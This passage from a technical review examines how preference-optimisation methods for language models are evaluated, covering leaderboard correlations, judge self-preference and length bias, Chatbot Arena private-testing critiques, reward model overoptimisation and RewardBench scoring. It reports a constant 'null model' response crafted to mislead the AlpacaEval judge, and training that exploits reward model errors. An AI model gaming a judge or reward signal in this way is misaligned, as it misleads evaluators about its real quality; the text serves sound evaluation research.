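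Li and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.986 for Arena-Hard, a figure the benchmark's users often quote. That correlation applies only with style control in both the benchmark scores and the human votes. Most of the papers on new losses discussed above report Arena-Hard scores without style control.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the correlations fell because newer models are stronger and harder to rank. Their human ranking also removes the effect of style, so favouring the same formatting as the voters does not raise a benchmark's correlation.

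### Measuring a model by how well it judges

Liu and colleagues made their comparison to test their own benchmark, AlignEval, which scores a model only on how well it judges other models' responses, not on the responses it writes. This works only if models that are better at judging responses are also better at writing them.

Liu and colleagues first tested whether models that write better responses are also better judges, using 15 models and treating GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. They ranked the models as writers by having GPT-4o compare each model's responses with a reference. They then had each model judge the same kind of pairs, and ranked the models as judges by how well they agreed with GPT-4o. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.84 on AlpacaEval's. These figures exclude every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two responses swapped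 places, which was 51% of the Arena-Hard pairs and 58% of the AlpacaEval ones. With those pairs included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74.

The finished benchmark has 2,671 pairs, with labels from either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the 23 models, AlignEval's correlation with the Arena was 0.856 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.885 with Claude's, which is better than AlpacaEval and slightly worse than Arena-Hard. Averaging a model's AlignEval rank with its rank on IFEval raised the correlation to 0.946 for both versions.

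However, IFEval is probably the main reason for that. Its 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, so it needs no AI judge. It reached 0.919 alone, and averaging with it raised Arena-Hard to 0.946 and AlpacaEval's LC win rate to 0.925.

AlignEval is a poor fit for methods that teach a model to judge, because such training could raise the score without improving the model's responses. Liu and colleagues warn of this, and Yuan and colleagues' results show it happening. When they added examples of judging to their model's SFT data, its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% of pairs, but its responses were no better. GPT-4 preferred them on 30.5% of prompts and preferred those of the model trained without the extra examples on 30.9%.

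### Fitting a benchmark to preferences

Another approach keeps the questions of an existing benchmark and changes how much each one counts. In Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, the starting point is a collection of results from 4,576 models on six standard benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics and graduate-level science. The method gives each question a weight. A model's total is $s_i = w \cdot x_i$, where $x_i$ lists its results on the individual questions and $w$ lists the weights. For each pair in which model $i$ ranks above model $j$ in the target preferences, training minimises

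$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

This equals $-\log\sigma(s_i - s_j)$, the same form as the DPO loss, with whole models in place of responses.

Gutierrez and colleagues learned benchmark weights on small and medium-sized models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. Reweighting raised the rank correlation between the benchmarks' total and a ranking by helpfulness from 0.15 to 0.71. When a different reward model supplied the target ranking, the correlation rose only from 0.04 to 0.33, and the best single task alone reached 0.31.

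Ordinary test questions therefore help predict which models a reward model will favour, though how much they help depends heavily on the reward model. The experiment is weaker evidence about human preference, because no human ranked the 4,576 models. Reward models produced the target rankings by scoring responses to IFEval's prompts. The method also needs about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, although Gutierrez and colleagues found that 20 models could be enough if one knew in advance which to choose.

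### Close variants of one model

All these correlations come from comparing models that differ a great deal. Papers on preference optimisation compare versions of a single checkpoint, which are harder to rank, so a benchmark that ranks very different models correctly can still misrank these versions.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a benchmark score is a model's true strength with people plus an independent error. If true strength has a standard deviation of $s$ across the models and the error has a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation between score and strength is

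$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.98 implies that $e$ is about a fifth of $s$. If the models' strengths have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, the error is about 20 points. Now suppose that someone applies the same benchmark to several versions of one checkpoint, whose strengths have a standard deviation of only 15 points. The error is as large as before, so the correlation falls to about 0.6. (The formula describes ordinary correlation rather than rank correlation, but the two behave similarly here.)

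Liu and colleagues' published scores show the same effect. Across all 23 models, the correlation with human votes was 0.746 for AlpacaEval's LC win rate and 0.905 for Arena-Hard. Among the ten models that voters ranked highest, the correlations work out at about 0.16 and 0.34. Ten models give only a rough estimate, but these ten come from five developers and are far more varied than the models in a typical comparison of losses.

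Li and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using checkpoints from one training run as their example. They propose a stricter measure, in which a pair of models counts as +1 if the benchmark and the Arena both separate the two models with confidence and agree on the winner, −1 if they disagree, and 0 if either fails to separate them. MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.899 with the Arena but averaged only 0.266 on this measure, compared with 0.825 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0.909 for Arena-Hard.

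The formula also assumes that the error does not depend on how a model was trained, which is doubtful for automated preference optimisation. If the annotator and the judge both give higher ratings to a feature that people do not value, training makes that feature more common in the model's outputs, and the error grows in the method's favour.

### Chatbot Arena as a standard

Dubois and colleagues call the human ranking a "silver standard", since internet voters may reward surface features over qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find responses, rather than how models perform in long tasks with real consequences.

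Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which analyses 2 million votes on 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The site's operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), also has a stake. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

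Singh and colleagues object most strongly to private testing. Meta tried 27 unreleased variants on the site in the month before it launched Llama 4. If a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best one, its score will tend to be inflated by chance. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

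Arena correctly replied that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the best of many scores is exploiting that noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but give inconsistent figures. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 Elo points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

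A rough calculation supports Arena on how much of the gain is due to chance. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 Elo points, so the best of 50 identical models would look about 14 points too strong on average. Bigger gains require real differences in how often the variants win votes. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Arena thinks it is good for developers to use the site to find their best model. The main question is whether the version that wins votes is better in general or only better suited to the site's voters.

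Arena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this reply disappointing, pointing out that developers can still pick the highest-scoring variant. Arena has since said that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. New votes would remove most of the luck from the score, but not any advantage from picking a variant that suits the voters' tastes.

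The other main complaint is unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. They also trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of training data from the Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard's prompts. The win rate rose to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly.

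Arena notes that an AI judge scored this experiment, so it does not show that such data would raise a model's rating with human voters. Arena-Hard is also one of the main benchmarks in papers on preference optimisation, and training on prompts from the same source more than doubled the score on it without improving general knowledge. Arena-Hard scores are therefore a fair way to compare two methods only if the models were trained on similar prompts.

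Finally, the Arena's ratings combine votes from different periods. Singh and colleagues count 205 models that the site had effectively stopped showing to voters. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% to 43.5% in under two years, but a retired model keeps a rating based on the older mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Arena says it will mark retired models clearly.

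Correlations across 20 or 38 very different models stay high despite these distortions, because errors of 10 to 40 points can reorder only models with similar scores. But the errors are as large as the differences between training methods, such as SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which was equivalent to 31 Elo points.

### Judges that favour their own data and their own responses

Controlled experiments can reveal biases that would not be visible in a ranking of many models. In preference leakage, for example, a judge favours models trained on data generated by that judge or a related model. Tsai and colleagues cite experiments that found an average leakage score of about 24% when one model both generated the training data and acted as judge. The score was about 3–9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family.

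In Tsai and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was both annotator and judge. Much more often, the annotator and judge are different models from the same family, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo is the standard judge on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A model trained on UltraFeedback's original labels may therefore have an advantage over one trained on labels from an unrelated annotator such as PairRM. If so, part of the measured difference between two methods comes from the choice of annotator.

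Judges can also favour responses they wrote themselves, which is called self-preference. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same responses on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo's responses as the reference throughout. Each row gives one judge's win rates for the four tested models:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
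| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Every judge put the models in the same order, and neither Claude 3 Opus nor Mistral Large scored its own responses higher than GPT-4 Turbo's. Self-preference did affect the gaps between scores. When Claude replaced GPT-4 Turbo as judge, Claude's score rose by 2.9 points and the other three models' scores fell. With Mistral Large as judge, every score rose, but its own rose by 12.8 points and the others by 4.1 to 9.6. These shifts are too small to reorder the four models, but they are as large as many of the gains that papers report for a new loss function.

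Self-preference can change the rankings when models are closer in quality. In Liu and colleagues' results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of 23 models on AlignEval with Claude's labels and tenth with GPT-4o's. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o ranked second with GPT-4o's labels and joint seventh with Claude's. Human voters ranked the two models next to each other.

Using several judges brings scores closer to human preference. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did and Anthropic's lower. Combining its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias and raised the correlation with the Arena from 0.932 to 0.965.

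### Style and length

A judge's bias towards long or heavily formatted responses is harder to interpret, because people share it to some degree. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because human annotators had shown similar biases. This became a problem once developers were competing on a leaderboard and could exploit the bias much further than human preferences would justify.

The clearest cases of response length affecting judge scores involve automated preference optimisation. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard in March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO on PairRM's preferences had a raw win rate of 34.9%, above Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. The Mistral entry used the best of 16 responses to each prompt, and its responses were almost twice as long as Claude's. Controlling for length lowered its score to 30.0% and raised Claude's to 40.4%. Two other entries that used PairRM each lost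 eight places, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were short, gained 20.

Formatting by itself can also change a judge's scores. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct different instructions about style and had GPT-4 Turbo score the responses on Arena-Hard. The model scored 44.5% by default and 37.5% when they told it not to use Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. Style control reduced that gap from 7.0 points to 1.8.

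Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot game the style-controlled score by changing length or formatting. Their results do show that adding length or formatting no longer raises the score, but adding formatting can lower it. When a model was instructed to use more Markdown, its basic score stayed almost unchanged at 44.9%, while its style-controlled score fell from 41.7% to 34.9%. Either the extra formatting came with worse content or the correction takes away too much. A method that changes how a model formats its responses could therefore look better or worse than it is under either score.

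### A constant response that beat real models

The most extreme result comes from a "null model" that ignores the prompt and always returns the same text. Tsai and colleagues report that it reached an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with text that researchers had designed to mislead the judge. The best of the 23 real models in Liu and colleagues' comparison scored 57.0%.

No one would prefer a response unrelated to their question, so in this case the score did not reflect human preference at all. The length correction did not prevent this because it adjusts only for length. This was a deliberate attack, and it does not imply that ordinary preference optimisation produces anything similar. However, it limits what can be concluded from the 0.98 correlation, which was measured on models whose developers had mostly not optimised against the judge. Automated preference optimisation, by contrast,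 trains a model to satisfy an AI annotator that may share the judge's weaknesses.

### Human evaluations of the trained models

The direct way to test whether judge scores reflect human preference is to have people compare the trained models' responses. Yuan and colleagues did this for *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using 50 prompts drawn at random from their 256-prompt test set. They compared the SFT baseline with three versions of their model. The first version was trained from the same base model and on the same supervised data as the baseline, plus examples of judging. One round of DPO on preference pairs the model had made itself produced the second version, and another round produced the third. Three of the paper's authors judged each pair of responses without knowing which model had written which, and the majority decided the winner.

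The advantage over the baseline grew with each version, as it did in GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4 preferred the final model on 62.5% of all 256 prompts and the baseline on 9.8%. A lead of that size would be clear even with 50 prompts, where the margin of error is about 19 points. But 50 prompts are too few to confirm that the second round of DPO improved on the first, because the two models' leads over the baseline differed by only 18 points in GPT-4's verdicts.

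Length also complicates the result. The model's average response on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters before training on self-made pairs to 2,552 after the second round, and the human comparison did not correct for length. The raters may have liked longer responses for the same reasons GPT-4 did. They may also have been able to guess which response came from the later model.

Yang and colleagues asked people to compare RLCD with a rival method, but Yuan and colleagues did not do this for their own method. Comparisons between rival methods need far more prompts than comparisons with a baseline. SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 implies that it would win about 54.5% of direct comparisons. If people preferred SimPO at the same rate, a human evaluation with one verdict per prompt would need nearly 1,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference, about 20 times as many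 as Yuan and colleagues used.

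## Evidence from reward models

Few researchers could afford to track a model's quality through training with a new human evaluation at every checkpoint, but a reward model can score the same responses automatically. Papers often call this kind of work "reward optimisation", but the phrase has two meanings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use it for raising a language model's score under a reward model, so a good result means that the language model writes better responses. Xiang and colleagues use it for training a better reward model on generated preference pairs, so a good result means that the reward model ranks other models' responses more accurately.

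### Overoptimisation curves

Every reward model makes mistakes, and training a language model against one pushes it towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Overoptimisation occurs when training goes so far that the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

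They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the model had moved from its starting checkpoint by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right]$$

This is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, averaged over responses that the optimised model writes. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 16 responses gives a KL of 1.8 and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

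$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses, and falls to zero at $d = 5$. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls more gradually.

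Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, but the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using values of $n$ up to 1,000, also predicted the results for values up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold score that a model could reach, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so two methods at the same KL may not have optimised equally hard.

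Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with current models and asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, used to train the proxy. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true reward is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL that training may use, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting checkpoint cannot raise this limit.

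In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy. Returns diminish quickly under both curves. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

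This matters for automated methods, whose main attraction is that extra pairs are easy to produce. The experiment may even overstate how useful extra pairs are, because its labels came from the gold model, with at most random noise added. An AI annotator also makes systematic errors, which more labels from the same annotator would repeat.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, the constant in the loss that controls how far the model tends to move from the reference model. In place of a gold reward model,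 GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs that could move far from the starting checkpoint peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest model was more resistant. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

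IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation, probably because its loss sets a target margin between chosen and rejected responses and penalises the model for overshooting it as well as for falling short. The DPO loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the margin grows.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that a finite set of pairs leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely before training. The dataset contains two contradictory pairs: A is preferred to B in one, and B to A in the other. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever A and B are equally likely. A model that gives them 50% each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even though the data contain no information about C. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible responses, so training can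 shift probability towards text that no annotator has seen.

Their results also show that a common measure of training progress is a poor guide to win rate. The measure is how often ranking responses by the trained model's log-ratios agrees with the labels. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no relationship with win rate. For IPO, the relationship was weak and disappeared among models of the same size.

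These were small models from before 2025, trained on a fixed dataset, but *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still describes the hump-shaped curve as common to losses of this type. Its proposed variant of DPO reached a higher peak than the original. The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on when training stops, and a comparison at one value of $\beta$ and one checkpoint may measure one method near its peak and the other past it.

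### The training reward model and a held-out one

When a reward model has annotated the training data or supplied the training signal, a higher score from it shows mainly that the optimisation worked. For example, its score might be true quality plus an independent random error, with both normally distributed and varying equally across responses. If training then selects responses that score 2 points above average, their true quality is on average only 1 point above average, and error accounts for the other point.

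A held-out reward model, which played no part in training, can correct this to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, it will rate the same responses 1 point above average, which is right. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will rate them 1.5 points above average, overstating the gain by half.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models' mistakes overlap. They pretrained the same T5 language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 performed almost equally well on ordinary validation data. For summarisation, the mid-sized models averaged 69.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

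The reward models disagreed much more about responses that one of them had selected than about other responses. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, it rated its picks higher than any other reward model did. Reward models from the same pretraining run also rated the picks too highly, while those from other runs gave them significantly lower scores. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Testing with a held-out reward model is therefore of little use if it shares a base model with the one used in training. Many public reward models start from a Llama or Qwen checkpoint, so two with different names may share a base model.

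Reward models trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model as an evaluator, but because they had trained it on the same preference data, they added a separate AI judge, PaLM 2. They also tried training against an average of five reward models. This reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it, because all five could make the same mistake. For instance, all five overrated formulaic answer formats, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused them.

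In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ended the training of a 106-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model. During training they tracked the reward model's score on Arena-Hard prompts, which were not in the training set. New prompts test whether the improvement carries over to other questions, but not whether the model is exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Better evidence comes from a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which also preferred the new version. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard 2.0 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

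### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 score accuracy

Researchers usually test a reward model by having it rank responses whose order is already known. *RewardBench* (2024) consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

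*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one correct response against three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would put the correct response first about 73% of the time (0.9³) if its three comparisons were independent. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked AI systems, whereas *RewardBench* drew many of its pairs from existing tests, including AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

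The ties domain uses prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to test whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, which a single pair cannot test. The domain score also depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The spread matters because a reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would train a language model to always answer "red".

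Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in Malik and colleagues' results was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which averaged 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and scored 98.4% on focus but 66.3% on precise instruction-following. Both benchmarks remain in use; *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on each, but leaves out RewardBench 2's ties domain because it does not fit a test in which the judge picks one best response.

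### Self-Steering Optimization's reward models

Xiang and colleagues used the original RewardBench to test the pairs from their method, Self-Steering Optimization (SSO). Like RLCD, SSO builds its pairs from contrasting instructions. It also trains a separate copy of the model to generate the data, so that the rejected responses are closer to what the model would normally write. They compared SSO with a simpler automated method, principle-based automated alignment (PBAA), which uses contrasting instructions without this training.

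SSO beat both PBAA and UltraFeedback in most of the chat tests. For the reward test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained as a reward model on each dataset in turn. Each dataset was then added to Skywork's collection of 80,000 labelled pairs.

| Training pairs | Number | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 79.5 | 96.9 | 61.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
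| PBAA | 60,000 | 78.9 | 96.9 | 59.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 |
| SSO | 60,000 | 80.0 | 95.3 | 59.0 | 77.4 | 88.3 |
| Skywork | 80,000 | 84.5 | 91.6 | 78.6 | 88.2 | 79.7 |
| Skywork + UltraFeedback | 140,000 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 72.7 | 89.1 | 83.9 |
| Skywork + PBAA | 140,000 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 75.1 | 86.5 | 79.0 |
| Skywork + SSO | 140,000 | 86.3 | 93.9 | 75.4 | 86.6 | 89.3 |

SSO's half-point lead over UltraFeedback is weak evidence of a real difference. A score of 80% on 2,985 prompts has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and changing only the seeds in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment moved accuracy by a similar amount. Xiang and colleagues report one score per dataset, with no spread across seeds.

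SSO scored 8.1 points higher than UltraFeedback in reasoning but lower in the other three categories. Without reasoning, the averages would be 79.3 for UltraFeedback, 78.0 for PBAA and 77.2 for SSO. The results support the narrower conclusion that SSO's pairs helped the reward model recognise good reasoning.

Adding SSO's pairs to Skywork's raised the average by 1.8 points. Reasoning improved by 9.6 points and ordinary chat by 2.3, while hard chat fell by 3.2 and safety by 1.6. The combined set is 75% larger than Skywork's alone, so some of the gain could come from having more data. Size cannot explain the whole gain, because adding the same number of PBAA pairs lowered the average by 1.0 and adding UltraFeedback raised it by only 0.6. The comparison does not include the best control, which would have been another 60,000 pairs of Skywork's own kind.

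### Does accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

A better RewardBench score is useful mainly if it leads to a better language model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to test whether it does. Their experiment was also a trial of automated preference optimisation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen response, and one from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. The researchers used DPO to train nine copies of Llama, one on each reward model's pairs, and entered them in Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes.

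The choice of annotator made a large difference. The best of the nine models scored 1,216 and the worst 1,172, while the untrained checkpoint scored 1,178. Five annotators improved the model, and four left its score about the same. Larger reward models were not reliably better, since the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the worst result. Several of the researchers had also helped develop Athene, the family of reward models that produced the top two results, though voters did not know which model was which.

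The RewardBench scores of these nine reward models correlated negatively with the votes. One reason may be that Frick and colleagues had picked models that already did well on RewardBench, which left only small differences between them.

Their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, did better. It includes 16,038 pairs with human votes and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program can check for correctness. Accuracy on the human-labelled pairs was the best predictor of the trained models' scores, with a correlation of 0.77. But because there were only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked this measure after comparing many on the same nine models. They also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did. If that holds more widely, SSO's losses in hard chat, the weakest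 category for its reward models, may matter more than its higher average.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, obtained more comparisons by using artificial errors. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 combinations, they calculated how much of the possible gain a language model kept when it optimised for the proxy:

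$$\frac{J(\text{proxy-trained}) - J(\text{start})}{J(\text{gold-trained}) - J(\text{start})}$$

$J$ is the average gold score. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative ratio means that training made the language model worse. The rank correlation between this ratio and a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's prompts was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to very different results.

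If a reward model's errors were purely random, its accuracy would be enough to predict how much of the apparent gain was real. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, in which half the gain was real, a reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, and any other reward model with the same accuracy would also keep half the gain. Some of Wen and colleagues' results were far from what random errors would produce. With one gold model, the true score hardly fell as optimisation continued, while with another it declined for nearly every proxy. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, even though a few large errors that a language model can find and exploit do more damage than many small ones.

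Later work has found the same weakness in newer models:

- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a higher Arena-Hard score. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make responses longer, while training against a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.
- *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. It used each to train the same Qwen3-8B model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but in one of them the trained model's performance collapsed.
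- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models adapt to individual users, predicted later results better than two similar benchmarks did. Even so, its rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) changes the measure of reward model accuracy to give more weight to wrong rankings that would mislead reinforcement learning and less to harmless ones. This usually improved the measure's correlation with the trained model's performance across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation could still be weak.

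The best reward model also depends on which language model it will train, so a single accuracy score cannot identify it. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling, but that performance in reinforcement learning could drop sharply if the reward model and the language model came from different families. This complicates evaluation, because the reward model from the same family that works best in training is a poor choice for scoring the result.

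Xiang and colleagues tested their reward models only on RewardBench, so it is unknown whether a reward model trained on SSO's pairs would produce a better language model. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a design that could answer this question. It trains four copies of a language model from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, settings and generation budget, and changes only the reward model. Evaluators unconnected to the four reward models then score the results.

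## The method authors' own trials across models

Most evidence on whether a method works on more than one language model comes from the researchers who proposed it. They choose the models, run the baselines and decide how much to tune each one. Most use the same few models, which makes their results easier to compare but leaves the methods untested on much larger or newer models.

### The SimPO grid

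Meng and colleagues trained every loss in their comparison from four starting checkpoints and encouraged other researchers to adopt the same four. For two of them, they took the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on about 200,000 conversations from a dataset called UltraChat. The other two were the instruct models that Mistral and Meta had already released. The scores are LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

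| Starting checkpoint | Training pairs | Before | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 6.4 points (75 Elo) |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | UltraFeedback | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 3.8 points (41 Elo) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Own responses | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 5.3 points (44 Elo) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Own responses | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 4.4 points (31 Elo) |

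SimPO beat DPO from all four checkpoints, and also did so on Arena-Hard, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. This consistency is better evidence than any single lead, because most of the leads are close to what chance could produce. It is still weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because all four comparisons use the same prompts and judge.

The grid does not isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint, because the training pairs change along with it. Even which kind of checkpoint gained more depends on the scale used to measure the gain. SimPO added 13.1 and 15.8 percentage points to the SFT checkpoints and 15.0 and 18.7 to the instruct ones. In Elo points, which allow for the SFT checkpoints' very low starting scores, the SFT checkpoints gained more, with increases of 190 and 252 compared with about 145 for each instruct checkpoint.

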